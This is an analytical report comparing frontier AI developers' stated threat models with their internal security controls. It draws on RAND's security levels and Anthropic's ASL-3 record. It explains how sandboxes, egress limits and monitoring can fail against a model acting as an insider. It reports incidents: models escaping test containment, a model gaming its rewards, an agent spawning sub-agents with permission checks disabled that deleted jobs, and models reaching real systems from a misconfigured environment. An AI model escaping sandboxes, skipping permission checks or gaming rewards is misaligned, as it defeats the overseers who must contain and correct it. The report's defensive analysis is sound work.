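# Whether AI developers' internal security matches the risks they say their models pose

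## Threat models, security levels and how to compare a claim with a control

Frontier AI models are the most capable AI systems of their time. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train and test them on large private computer networks. These companies also publish threat models, which describe who or what might cause harm, by what means, and what needs protecting. For example, an AI model might help a criminal break into computer systems or help a novice make a biological weapon, thieves might copy it, or it might act against the people who run it. Developers usually set out their threat models in a safety framework, a published policy that ties dangerous capabilities to required safeguards. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, compared twelve such policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and found that eleven included measures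 against model theft.

Suppose a company announces that its new model can find zero-days, which are software flaws unknown to the software's maker when someone first exploits them, and can write working attacks that use them. The company then runs this model on its own network to train it further, test it and let staff work with it. To judge whether the company's security is as strong as its threat model requires, we need to know what that network must withstand. This is a practical concern, because during a test in July 2026, OpenAI's models got out of an environment meant to contain them.

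### The working parts

A trained model consists of its weights, a very large set of numbers. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, points out that someone who stole the weights would need only suitable hardware and knowledge of the model's architecture to run the model, and that the weights may reveal some of the architecture. The developer's filters and usage monitoring would not apply to the stolen copy. RAND put the size of frontier models in the terabytes, and moving that much data is slow, which helps defenders.

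An agent is a model that acts through tools, such as a command line or a browser, over many steps. The model writes a command, ordinary software runs it, and the model uses the result to write the next command. So the harm an agent can do depends a great deal on what the machine running its commands can read and which other machines it can reach.

Developers run agents in training as well as in finished products. In a reinforcement learning run, a model attempts tasks and the training software adjusts it towards whatever scores well. Many of those tasks involve writing and running code. An evaluation uses similar tasks to measure the model without changing it, and a cyber evaluation measures how well it can attack computer systems.

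To keep all this code from affecting anything else, developers run it in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment. Most sandboxes are partitions created by software on a shared machine, and that software can have flaws. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists "breakout" among the threats to AI data centres. In a breakout, an attacker inside a partition gains access to the underlying machine or to the memory of a neighbouring partition.

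Complete isolation is awkward because coding tasks often need software libraries from the internet. A common compromise is a package service, an internal server that fetches software for machines with no direct connection. Egress controls then limit which destinations and services traffic leaving the network can reach, and how much data it can carry. The package service connects to both the isolated machines and the internet, which makes it useful but also means isolation can fail there.

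Credentials are the passwords, keys and tokens that prove an identity to a system and grant rights in it. An agent that finds a credential gains those rights. Monitoring includes logs, alarms and, for AI systems, chain-of-thought monitoring, which is the automated reading of a model's written reasoning and actions for signs of misbehaviour. An alarm can prevent harm only if a person or program acts on it in time.

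The whole system can fail without an exotic flaw in any of these parts. A misconfiguration, a wrong setting that leaves a system open, is enough. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reports that experts judged exploiting exposed credentials and misconfigurations to be feasible for amateurs. The usual answer is defence in depth, which uses several independent controls so that one failure does not open the whole system. Independence matters because two sandboxes that rely on the same software may both be breached through one flaw in it.

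### Why cyber evaluations run without safeguards

Developers train the models they release to refuse requests for help with an attack, but they often remove the refusals for a cyber evaluation. A model that refuses a task gets a low score whether or not it could have done the task. Seven of the twelve policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* include an intention to test models in a way that does not underestimate what they can do. Testing without refusals also fits the theft threat model, because someone who stole the weights could retrain the model to stop refusing.

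In a cyber evaluation, the developer deliberately gives a highly capable model attack tools and an instruction to break into something, and removes its refusals, the one safeguard inside the model. The sandbox then has to protect the network without the help of those refusals. This can go wrong even if the model has no hostile aim. It is told to attack a practice target, but if it can get a good score by exploiting a flaw in the sandbox, only the sandbox and the controls around it can keep the attack within the exercise.

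Timing makes the comparison harder because an evaluation can measure an ability only once the model has it. By then, the model may have been running code on the developer's network for weeks during training. If the developer waits for the test result before strengthening the test environment, the test itself runs in the weaker environment.

### The thief, the insider and the model

An outside thief starts with no access and wants the model's weights. RAND catalogued 38 ways to reach them, from deceptive emails to armed break-ins, and warned that strength against one kind of attack does not make up for weakness against another. To defend the weights, a developer can keep few copies, encrypt them, and have staff use the model through software that cannot output the whole file. It can also limit how fast data leaves. At one megabyte per second, a terabyte takes more than eleven days to get out.

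Insiders start with valid credentials, so perimeter defences do little to stop them. US government policy, as quoted in *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (2026), defines the risk as an insider using authorised access "wittingly or unwittingly" to do harm, which covers careless staff as well as spies. The controls are to give fewer people access, require two people to approve sensitive actions, keep logs that the insider cannot edit, and vet those with the most access. Much of this is personnel work. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Updates Insider Threat Guide*, the US cybersecurity agency CISA wrote its guide for security and human resources staff, and revised it in September 2026 with new guidance on AI and other topics.

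The model itself is also a potential threat, since it already runs code inside the developer's systems with permission. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* argues that AI models will pose the same insider risks as human staff, and Guo and Tomlinson likewise write that the autonomy of agents makes them "insiders". The comparison works well for access and for intent, since insiders can cause harm without malice. It is weaker for remedies, because a developer cannot check a model's references or rely on its fear of prosecution, and may be running thousands of copies at once, each working faster than a reviewer can read.

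A model may also have no use for the weights. An agent trying to finish a task might need an answer file, a password or a connection to an outside server, all of which involve very little data. The cap that delays a thief for eleven days lets a stolen password through instantly. The controls that matter against the model are sandboxes that withstand attack, egress rules that block all but a few named destinations, keeping useful credentials out of reach, and monitoring fast enough to halt a run.

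The developer has advantages against its own model that it lacks against a thief. It controls when the model runs and in what environment, it can read at least some of the model's reasoning, and it can have the model attack its own sandbox first and then fix the weaknesses this reveals.

These adversaries can also combine. An outsider can plant text on a web page that redirects an agent when it reads the page, a technique called prompt injection, and then act with the agent's access. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe how restricted material can also be exposed without an attack, when an internal coding assistant with broad access shows it to an employee who was not supposed to see it.

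### RAND's scale

People in this field who say a company is "at SL3" are using a scale from RAND's 2024 report. RAND interviewed more than thirty experts, including security staff at frontier AI companies and government specialists. It sorted attackers into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, and defined a matching security level for each. The classes describe an operation by its people, time, money and prior access.

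| Attacker class | Rough size of the operation | Typical case | Matching level |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person of limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | Hobbyists | SL1 |
| OC2 | One capable professional, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers | SL2 |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider with fewer resources but real access | Crime syndicates, disgruntled employees | SL3 |
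| OC4 | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, plus state resources | Standard operations by leading state groups | SL4 |
| OC5 | 1,000 specialists with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, several years, up to $1 billion | The few top priorities of the most capable states | SL5 |

Each class by definition has all the capacities of the classes below it. RAND also drew up a benchmark for each level, a list of the measures it estimated to be the minimum for a system at that level.

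SL3 is the first level that addresses insider threats. Its benchmark is designed for attackers with access or abilities the defender did not expect, and it includes two independent layers of security, fewer people with access to the weights, and narrow software interfaces to them. The SL4 benchmark replaces trust in software with hardware protection at the points where security matters most, including hardware limits on how fast data can leave, and increases the number of layers to four. RAND expected this to reduce productivity considerably. The SL5 benchmark includes eight layers and, except where the weights are used to serve customers, a network with no connection to the outside world. RAND wrote in 2024 that achieving SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably take help from national security agencies.

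The extra layers are meant to stop attackers who have many zero-days. RAND distinguished an attacker who has two from one who has fifty. Software-based monitoring and a modest number of layers can work against the first, but the second can defeat them because getting through each layer takes only one more flaw. In 2024 it was reasonable to assume that only a state would have fifty, since a single zero-day sold for $10,000 to $2.5 million. With a model that finds zero-days by itself, like the company's, an attacker can have many without a large budget. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, found that the AI of April 2026 made offensive cyber capabilities much more widely available than the language models of 2025 had, even to people without special expertise. RAND's earlier study had found no statistically significant help from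 AI.

RAND placed human insiders in OC3 on the assumption that they have much access and comparatively little skill. A model that can find zero-days in quantity has an insider's access and a skill that RAND associated with states. It is still not a full OC4 attacker, because it has no agents to bribe a technician, no legal cover and no means of tapping a telephone network. SL4's rules about guards and stray electronic signals are mostly irrelevant to it, but SL4's measures against plentiful zero-days do apply, namely more layers of protection and limits that software alone cannot lift. A developer that says its model has this ability but relies on a single software sandbox falls well short of those measures, whatever security level it has reached against thieves.

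RAND limited its report "exclusively" to theft, copying or mimicry of model weights, and set aside tampering with models and misuse of them by customers. The report counted training, research and internal use among the environments that need protection, but its benchmarks address only how to keep the weights from getting out. RAND did not offer the benchmarks as a compliance standard. Its experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed deeply about the highest levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would hold off any attacker, and others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. A claim to be at a given level is therefore an estimate, and readers should ask who made it.

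### Specifying SL5 since 2024

Most later work has focused on the top of the scale. The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit effort founded in March 2025, published a first draft standard in March 2026. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges security chiefs from OpenAI and Anthropic among its contributors. The task force aims to make SL5 possible by 2028 or 2029, so that a developer could implement it within six months of deciding to. The draft therefore concentrates on things that take years to arrange, such as buildings and specialised chips.

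Its design places "weight enclaves", the only systems that touch the protected weights, inside a network with no external connections. The network is housed in rooms built to rules that the US government uses for classified material. Nothing runs in an enclave until it has passed testing and been cryptographically signed, and nobody may write code there interactively. Operations on the weights need two people's approval. A physical limit on outgoing bandwidth is meant to stop the weights leaving even if every other measure fails.

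The draft also covers AI agents that do research, since its main use case is a laboratory close to automating its own research. Models run their experiments outside the enclaves, in confined machines with limited privileges. Thiergart and colleagues call misaligned models, whose behaviour departs from what their developers intended, "a distinct form of insider threat". They expect defences against states to address much of this threat too, and they leave measures specific to such models to later revisions. This expectation is partly right, because a network with no outside connection would keep an escaped agent off the internet. It would do less to protect the research code and other experiments on the same network, where a model attempting sabotage would be working.

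RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* is a design for purpose-built SL5 facilities that run finished models behind one-way data links. Its limited connectivity and fixed software would be difficult to work with in a research cluster, where the code changes constantly. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extended the five levels from weights to research know-how, which is harder to protect because people also remember it and talk about it. The draft by Guo and Tomlinson is groundwork for future guidelines and sets no requirements.

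Ordinary practice has fallen short of these standards. In *Security*, a talk from May 2025, a leader of the SL5 Task Force said that model weights were sometimes still on researchers' own hardware and laptops, though the speaker named no company. RAND's benchmark rules this out from SL2 upward.

### Comparing a claim with a control

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose that independent auditors should verify what AI companies claim about safety and security, and then judge the companies' practices against their own stated policies, the law and the best practice in the industry. They want audits to cover internal use of models as well as products. Their auditors would see confidential material. With public material alone, a more modest version of the same comparison is possible, in four steps:

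1. What does the developer say the model can do?
2. Which adversary does that imply?
3. Which control does that adversary require?
4. What does the public record show was in place?

Dates matter at every step. It would be unfair to judge a developer's January controls against a capability it first reported in June, unless it had predicted the capability earlier. Besides yes and no, the fourth step needs the answer "not disclosed" for cases where nothing is public. This answer counts neither for nor against the developer, because companies have good reasons to keep security details private. Brundage and colleagues also stress that public information rarely allows firm assurance.

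Tarnwood, an invented developer, announces in March that its new model found forty zero-days in widely used software and wrote working attacks for most of them without human help. In its safety framework, Tarnwood promises to protect the model's weights against criminal groups and insiders, which is roughly SL3.

For the second, the claim implies two adversaries. One is a state, because the model is now valuable enough for a state to try to steal, and Tarnwood's framework includes no commitment to defend against states. The other is the model itself during cyber evaluations, when it runs with its refusals removed.

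If the model itself is the only threat considered, the third step requires running it in a sandbox backed by a second barrier that does not rely on the same software. The model must have no direct route to the internet and no long-lived credentials within reach, and monitoring must be able to halt a run.

Little information is public, as is usually the case. Tarnwood's March announcement mentions "isolated environments" in one line. In June the company reported that a wrong setting had left a test machine with an open route to the internet for nine days, and that an engineer noticed it in a weekly review of the logs. That machine therefore had no egress control, and exploiting the gap required no zero-day. Monitoring existed but was far too slow to stop anything. Tarnwood has published nothing about a second barrier or about credentials, so both count as not disclosed.

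The June report contains no sign that anyone came close to obtaining the weights, and Tarnwood may have kept every promise in its safety framework. Even so, it used a machine with an open connection to the internet to run a model that it had described as able to break into widely used software, and no promise in the framework covered that.

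## Anthropic's ASL-3 Security Standard and the company's record against it

The fictional Tarnwood's promise to protect its weights against criminal groups and insiders resembles one that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, made in May 2025. That month Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and first applied the protections it calls AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3. These consist of a Deployment Standard, which covers misuse by customers, and a Security Standard, which covers theft of the weights. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) names the attackers that the Security Standard should stop and describes many of the controls, which is more detail than companies usually give about their own defences.

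As of May 2025, Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, required ASL-3 protections for any model that could significantly help people with basic technical training make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not established that Claude Opus 4 could do this but could no longer rule it out, so it applied the protections as a precaution. The standard leaves out some attackers because it began as a response to weapons of mass destruction.

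### Attackers in and out of scope

The Security Standard requires Anthropic to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". It covers hacktivists, criminal hackers, organised cybercrime groups, terrorist organisations, corporate espionage teams and ordinary employees. It covers state-sponsored programmes only when they use broad, untargeted techniques. It excludes states that single out Anthropic, for instance with a new chain of exploits or by recruiting an employee, and about ten non-state groups that have state-level resources and can build attacks using zero-day vulnerabilities.

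Anthropic left the strongest attackers out of the standard because it expected further testing to confirm that the model would add little to the harm they could already do. This is reasonable for biological weapons, because a model that can help someone with an undergraduate degree is of limited use to a state programme that employs specialists. The argument is much less convincing for a model that finds zero-days, since states would gain from a model that produces them in quantity.

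Anthropic's ASL-3 and RAND's SL3 have similar names but differ on insiders. SL3 covers insiders who have access to the systems that process model weights. The only insiders ASL-3 covers are "basic" ones, meaning people who have no access to those systems and cannot request even temporary access.

### The main controls

Anthropic reported more than 100 new controls and described four of them at some length: two-party authorisation, control of software on staff machines, change management and a limit on outgoing bandwidth.

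Anthropic requires two-party authorisation for access to the weights. An employee who needs access has to log in with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval at the time of the request. Someone who takes over one employee's account would still need a colleague's approval. The permission expires automatically.

Anthropic protects staff machines with binary allowlisting, which lets a computer run only programs the company has approved. The company claimed only that this control, together with detection software, blocks "less sophisticated malware".

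Change management makes it harder to slip a back door into the software that guards the weights. Some code changes need extra reviewers, every change must be cryptographically signed, and named teams are responsible for the most sensitive parts. Anthropic also uses Claude to help review routine changes, especially to less sensitive files. This is a sensible way to save time when guarding against an outside thief, but it gives the model a small part in checking the code around it, which is a concern if the model itself might be the adversary.

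Under the standard, Anthropic expected 5 to 10 per cent of employees to work on security, and it reported 5.2 per cent, including "security-adjacent" roles. In 2024 it had reported around 8 per cent, so the share appears to have fallen. Its list of unfinished work included "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls", which implies that some people or systems could still avoid some controls when the standard took effect. Outside auditors had reviewed an early design and suggested improvements, but the activation report gives no audit results on how well the finished controls worked.

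### What a bandwidth limit can stop

Anthropic considered its limit on outgoing bandwidth the most experimental of its controls. The limit caps how fast data can leave the computing environments that hold the model weights. A terabyte would take about 13 minutes to copy out at 10 gigabits per second, but about 9 days at 10 megabits per second. These figures are illustrative and are not Anthropic's.

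The limit only delays a theft, so its value depends on how quickly somebody notices the transfer and stops it. If the security team needs a full day, the limit has to be below about 93 megabits per second to prevent a full terabyte of weights from being copied out in that time. Legitimate traffic can fit under such a limit because text is small. Ten megabits per second is enough for about 300 four-kilobyte replies every second.

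In May 2025 Anthropic called its limits on outbound data "preliminary". It expected to lower them over time until even a thief who had broken into much of its network would find it very difficult to take the weights before being detected. It did not claim to have reached that point. Anthropic said that setting the limits had already helped by forcing it to find out how data was leaving its systems, and that they were a step towards keeping weights on networks with no outside connection, should that become necessary.

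A limit on the speed of outgoing traffic is as little use against an agent attacking another company as it is against the theft of a password. At 10 megabits per second, the agent could send out a malicious program of 100 kilobytes in less than a tenth of a second. A limit a hundred times stricter would stretch this to only eight seconds, while cutting legitimate traffic to about three replies per second. Only a limit on which destinations the agent can reach would stop it.

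### The change to the insider rule

Anthropic narrowed the standard about a week before it activated ASL-3. It had previously promised controls against most insider risk, excluding only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Version 2.2 of the policy, effective 14 May 2025, excluded all state-compromised insiders and all "sophisticated" insiders. Sophisticated insiders included anyone who had, or could request, access to systems that process model weights.

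Anthropic (2026) calls this "a minor revision" on its page of policy updates. Critics thought the change was larger, and accused the company of quietly weakening the standard at the last minute so that it could meet it. They also complained that the policy did not explain which systems count as processing weights. Readers' estimates of how many people the exclusion covered ranged from about 50 to about 3,000. The timing makes the accusation understandable, but it does not show that Anthropic would have failed to meet the earlier version. Anthropic recorded the change in its changelog and printed the new wording in full in the activation report.

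Anthropic explained its reasons in the changelog of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). The biological threat it had in mind involved large numbers of people using a model without safeguards, and it thought this was more likely to happen through a widely shared technique for bypassing the safeguards than through theft of the weights. It added that few employees might be capable of stealing them. For models that automate AI research, it said the main danger was sabotage by the AI systems themselves, which does not generally depend on theft.

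The biological part of this argument has a gap, because one employee who copied the weights and published them would give everyone a model without safeguards. Anthropic warned in its activation report that stolen weights would allow the persistent, unrestricted use at the centre of its threat model. The part about research automation describes the danger more persuasively, but it supports strong controls on AI systems inside the company, and the Security Standard contains no separate promise about such controls.

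The change may have mattered less in practice than its wording suggests. Anthropic stopped promising that its controls would be enough against an employee who can request temporary access to the weights, but it kept two-party authorisation, which constrains such an employee.

### Specific controls or general aims

The insider rule was one step in a longer move away from detailed promises. The first version of the policy, from September 2023, named specific measures for ASL-3. Staff would access model weights through managed interfaces instead of downloading them, Anthropic would limit how many queries each set of credentials could make to the model, and a dedicated red team would have ongoing access to the company's designs and code. Anthropic promised to publish a fuller list after RAND's report came out.

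In October 2024 Anthropic replaced these measures with the general aim of being highly protected against most attackers, along with criteria such as "perimeters and access controls" and "monitoring". Critics objected that these criteria were security themes and that outsiders could hardly tell whether the company had met them. They also noted that the 2023 policy had referred to "containment", which covers both a model copying itself out and a thief taking it, while the new standard covered only theft. Anthropic published 17 planned controls at the same time but described the list as "non-binding".

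The argument for flexibility is that nobody knows years ahead which controls will work best, so a company bound to an old list may spend engineering time on measures that no longer help. One of the critics later accepted this argument, but added that a strong version of the flexible approach needs outside auditors. Others pointed out that the 2024 text was more exact than its predecessor about which attackers it covered and how the company should check its defences. The bandwidth limit also supports the argument. A policy fixed to the October 2024 list would not have required it, yet seven months later Anthropic presented it as the most distinctive of its new controls.

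Because the standard doesn't set a fixed list of controls, readers have to trust Anthropic's judgement about whether a given set is good enough. An employee or a journalist might discover that a control on a fixed list was missing, but it is much harder to show that a company has failed to be "highly protected".

### What the policy requires now

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, calls the February 2026 rewrite of the Responsible Scaling Policy its most significant update yet. Version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026, commits Anthropic to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections. The company may change particular measures if the overall protection stays at least as strong, and it must report on them in Risk Reports every three to six months.

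For more dangerous models, Anthropic recommends that the whole industry adopt security "roughly in line with RAND SL4". This applies to models that could replace scarce experts in designing new biological or chemical weapons, and to models that could automate AI research. For models that could automate AI research, it also recommends controls that even a company's chief executive could not get around. Anthropic says it cannot commit to these recommendations on its own. It reasons that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It does commit to delaying development if necessary when it has a clear lead, or when all its competitors at the frontier have strong safety measures.

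Anthropic plans to do ambitious research into security against the best-resourced attackers and to keep central logs of all critical AI development. It would use AI to search the logs for worrying behaviour by insiders, and its policy counts AI systems as insiders. This addresses the threat from a company's own AI agents more directly than anything in the 2025 Security Standard. However, the security goals in Anthropic's published roadmap are public targets against which it grades itself, and it says they are not hard commitments.

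None of the policy's four capability thresholds covers attacks on computer systems. This is a serious omission, because cyber capability changed the most in 2026. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's commentary on the report Anthropic published that month, tests before release showed that Claude Mythos 5 was a significant advance in offensive cyber capability, and Anthropic restricted it to invited organisations. Claude Fable 5, the generally available model, has the same weights with more filters around them. Anyone who stole those weights would have the restricted model without any filters, yet no cyber threshold in the policy requires stronger protection for the weights.

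The Risk Report listed ten security controls for model weights, including the bandwidth limit and two-party approval. Anthropic blacked out caveats on six of them in the public version, and outsiders cannot tell which six. Sophisticated insiders and states with new chains of zero-days were still out of scope. Anthropic said no frontier developer, itself included, could yet withstand these attackers. It expected the problem to get harder, partly because its own efforts to close other routes to unrestricted use make stealing the weights more attractive.

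### The hardening effort of April 2026

In early April 2026, Anthropic's security team directed a company-wide effort to strengthen its defences, which took priority over other work, including research, where necessary. Anthropic explained in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) that "our exposure was growing faster than our defenses". The Mythos models had become capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers, and the company was using autonomous agents on a scale its older access controls and monitoring could not handle.

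Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Some researchers also temporarily left model training to work on safeguards and security, and product teams paused most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its normal work, and most had done so by early summer. The company set its computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default. It reduced the number of human and automated accounts with standing access to systems containing model weights or customer data, and it made internal services verify each other's identity before communicating. It also retired old infrastructure, isolated its workloads more strictly and improved its monitoring of individual machines.

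If this work introduced the default block on outbound traffic, then at least some clusters had previously allowed connections that no rule specifically forbade. That would mean that for roughly eleven months after activating ASL-3, Anthropic had a bandwidth limit to slow a thief but, on at least part of its network, lacked the equivalent control for an agent.

The reduction in accounts with standing access suggests the same thing. In October 2024 Anthropic planned to remove persistent, high-privilege access to model weights, and in May 2025 it described a system of temporary permissions. In April 2026 enough accounts still had standing access for a reduction to be worth reporting. Some of these accounts may have given access only to customer data, and access to a system that contains weights does not always include access to the weights. Anthropic has not published the number of accounts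 before or after the reduction.

None of this broke a promise, because the ASL-3 standard did not require clusters to block outbound traffic by default and excluded well-resourced attackers. But Anthropic was now worried about those attackers, so the standard no longer matched its own view of the threat. Anthropic also spent at least a month training a model of this kind before it started the hardening work that it thought such models required. It was already training Mythos Preview in February 2026, when it undid three days of that training because the model had learned to game its rewards, and the hardening effort began in April.

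Anthropic wrote that the effort "missed" evaluations, especially those run by outside companies. In July, it disclosed that Claude models had reached real systems from a partner's misconfigured test environment.

### Access through suppliers and an unmonitored agent

The clearest case of unauthorised access to Anthropic's models in 2026 occurred in April. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw in a data collection platform and obtained an API key, a credential that lets software send requests to a model. The key gave access to several models, including Mythos Preview, which was reachable for about two weeks. Anthropic says it contained the incident within 90 minutes of learning about it and closed the route the same day, and that the contractors did not get the weights or customers' data.

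The defences against weight theft therefore held. A stolen credential is also much less useful to an intruder than a copy of the weights, because Anthropic can cancel it at any time. Still, people without permission used a model that the company had restricted because of its abilities, and they needed neither a state's resources nor a terabyte of data. Anthropic responded quickly once it knew, but the two weeks are more worrying, because a skilled attacker could do a great deal with such a model in that time.

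Anthropic also disclosed that the filters that block help with biological weapons did not run on its human feedback platforms from May 2025, when ASL-3 began, until April 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that about 50,000 people had this access, and that outside vendors had vetted them, many with inadequate screening. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off the record of what they would have caught. Anthropic later searched the transcripts it had kept and found no evidence of worrying misuse. Because these people had permission to use the models, the failure falls under the Deployment Standard rather than the Security Standard. It still shows that a central ASL-3 control could be absent from a large part of the company's operations for eleven months.

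In another incident, an Anthropic employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Anthropic's logging and automated monitoring did not cover that employee's use of AI. Old instructions led the agent to start further agents with their permission checks turned off, and one of these deleted a large number of computing jobs. Anthropic was alerted by the missing jobs. It believes that agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this. It has since added controls that would very likely have stopped the agents from skipping their permission checks. In August, its monitoring still did not cover every employee or all use of sensitive clusters.

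The incident involved no outside attacker, and the damage was limited. But the agent had an insider's access to sensitive systems, and neither logs nor monitoring recorded what it did. ASL-3's measures against theft had little relevance to the incident.

### The delay announced in November 2026

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large amount of text and other data. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei wrote that the delay was mainly to improve "the security guarding its model weights" and the model's alignment. He said that the next generation would need a higher standard of both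 than Anthropic had at the time, and that no incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted the decision.

*Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from training and running models to safety projects. The company had reasons besides security to publicise these steps. It was facing mounting criticism from the AI safety community, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). Even so, the delay was a real setback in a race where, by Amodei's account, the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

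The timing could help Anthropic's security, because any fixes the company makes before pretraining will protect the new weights from the day they are created. With Mythos Preview, the main hardening effort came after training had begun.

Six weeks is a short time for this kind of work. Most of Anthropic's teams did not finish the work they began in early April until early summer, even with 150 extra engineers. Amodei's passage announcing the delay does not name the attackers that the higher standard is meant to stop. If they include the states that ASL-3 leaves out, Anthropic would need security close to RAND's SL4 benchmark, which it is unlikely to reach from ASL-3 by January.

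## Security promises by other developers and duties in law

Anthropic says which attackers it expects to stop and which it does not. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have also published safety frameworks, but most are vaguer about attackers. The frameworks also differ on whether their security promises cover models still in training. Laws in the European Union and California now turn some of these promises into legal duties, and a New York law will follow in January 2027.

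### OpenAI

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks what models can do in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and improving AI itself. In each category, a model is "High" if it makes an existing danger significantly worse and "Critical" if it creates a new kind of danger. A model is High in cybersecurity if it can automate either whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets or the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice.

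Once a model is High in any category, OpenAI writes that it "will require" certain security practices during development. These include several layers of defence, access limited to what each job needs, approval of critical changes by more than one person, security staff on call around the clock and regular outside audits. This wording makes the practices a commitment, but OpenAI describes the attackers only as "external and internal adversaries" and gives no level on RAND's scale. We can't tell whether it means to stop a criminal gang or an intelligence service. Anthropic's exclusions did show the limits of its promise.

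The framework treats a misaligned model as a separate source of harm. If a model is rated High in cybersecurity, OpenAI must have safeguards against misalignment before any "large-scale internal deployment". An appendix gives examples, such as limiting the model's internet access and credentials, but OpenAI says these examples are not a definitive checklist.

Zach Stein-Perlman's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* (2025) welcomed the attention to internal deployment but called the safeguards against misalignment inadequate. He objected that OpenAI did not say how sure it must be that a safeguard works, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment". He also noticed that only the cyber category triggers safeguards against misalignment. A model that gave every OpenAI researcher the equivalent of a capable engineering assistant would be High in self-improvement, but that category requires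 only the security practices. In a part of the framework about capabilities it is still studying, OpenAI does list a report on misalignment safeguards as a "potential response" for any High model.

A second OpenAI document, the *Frontier Governance Framework* from May 2026, describes how the company meets its legal obligations in California and the EU. It is more direct about the controls that matter against an agent: "Model execution is sandboxed, with restricted egress by default." But its coverage of internal use is narrower. The processes for assessing and reducing risk apply to models that OpenAI has released and only "in some cases" to models used internally, where the concern is a model getting around oversight.

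### Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and a Chinese proposal

Google DeepMind uses RAND's scale. In April 2026 it published version 3.1 of its framework, which raised the standard for misuse risks to "Security Level 2+", according to Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. This is RAND's SL2 with added measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state actors. RAND assigned insiders and organised criminal groups to SL3, so the new level probably lies between SL2 and SL3, which is low for a model that can find many zero-days.

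Google DeepMind has asked for stronger security where a model could speed up AI research. The February 2025 version of its framework recommended SL3 for models that substantially accelerate this research and SL4 for models that can automate it. In September 2025, the company extended its safety reviews to large internal deployments of models with advanced research abilities. Google DeepMind (2025) also says that it applies safety and security measures as part of normal development, before a model reaches a threshold. This covers unreleased models in principle, but the company does not specify a security level for these measures.

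Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) describes itself as "a set of protocols that aims to address severe risks". According to a summary by ConductAtlas, a corporate governance body must approve the company's safety argument before a model with critical capabilities becomes generally available. Failure would therefore delay the release, but a test cluster could have inadequate security for months without delaying it if the company fixed the problem before launch. Frontier Risk found the new governance section thin and the framework still dependent on the company's own judgement.

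Meta announced its current framework, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026). Meta's response depends on how far a model would "substantially contribute" to one of the catastrophic scenarios it has identified. The framework prescribes measures for when a model reaches the critical threshold and Meta can't reduce the risk. In the first version, from February 2025, Meta was to stop development, restrict access to a small number of experts and protect the model against hacking and theft as far as was "technically feasible and commercially practicable". Stopping development is a stronger response than Google DeepMind's, but the security promise is much weaker because it allows Meta to leave out a control on grounds of cost.

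xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, named an attacker in its framework of August 2025. It said that its security was good enough to prevent a motivated non-state actor from stealing critical information about its models. It did not tie this claim to any capability, so there was no provision for security to rise as the models improved. The framework's numerical targets were about how the models answer questions, such as how often they help with a forbidden request.

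Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute that trains its own models, and Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, published the best-known Chinese framework in July 2025. It sets "yellow lines" that serve as early warnings and "red lines" that developers should not cross. It is a proposal to developers in general and does not bind any company. Many leading Chinese developers let anyone download their finished models, so no one needs to steal those weights, but an agent running on the developer's own network during training still poses a risk.

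| Developer | What triggers stronger security | Attacker named | Security promised | Research systems and unreleased models | If the standard is not met |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2025) | High or Critical ability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement | "External and internal adversaries", ungraded; misaligned models | A list of practices for High; no published list for Critical | High: security practices during development. Critical: safeguards throughout development | High: no deployment. Critical: halt development until a standard exists |
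| Google DeepMind (2026) | Critical capability levels | For misuse: insiders and well-resourced non-state actors | For misuse: "Security Level 2+" | Some measures during development; reviews of some large internal deployments | No general release without approval |
| Meta (measures from the 2025 version) | Critical threshold for a catastrophic scenario | Hackers and thieves, ungraded | Restricted access; protection where feasible and commercially practicable | Yes, once a model in development is critical | Stop development |
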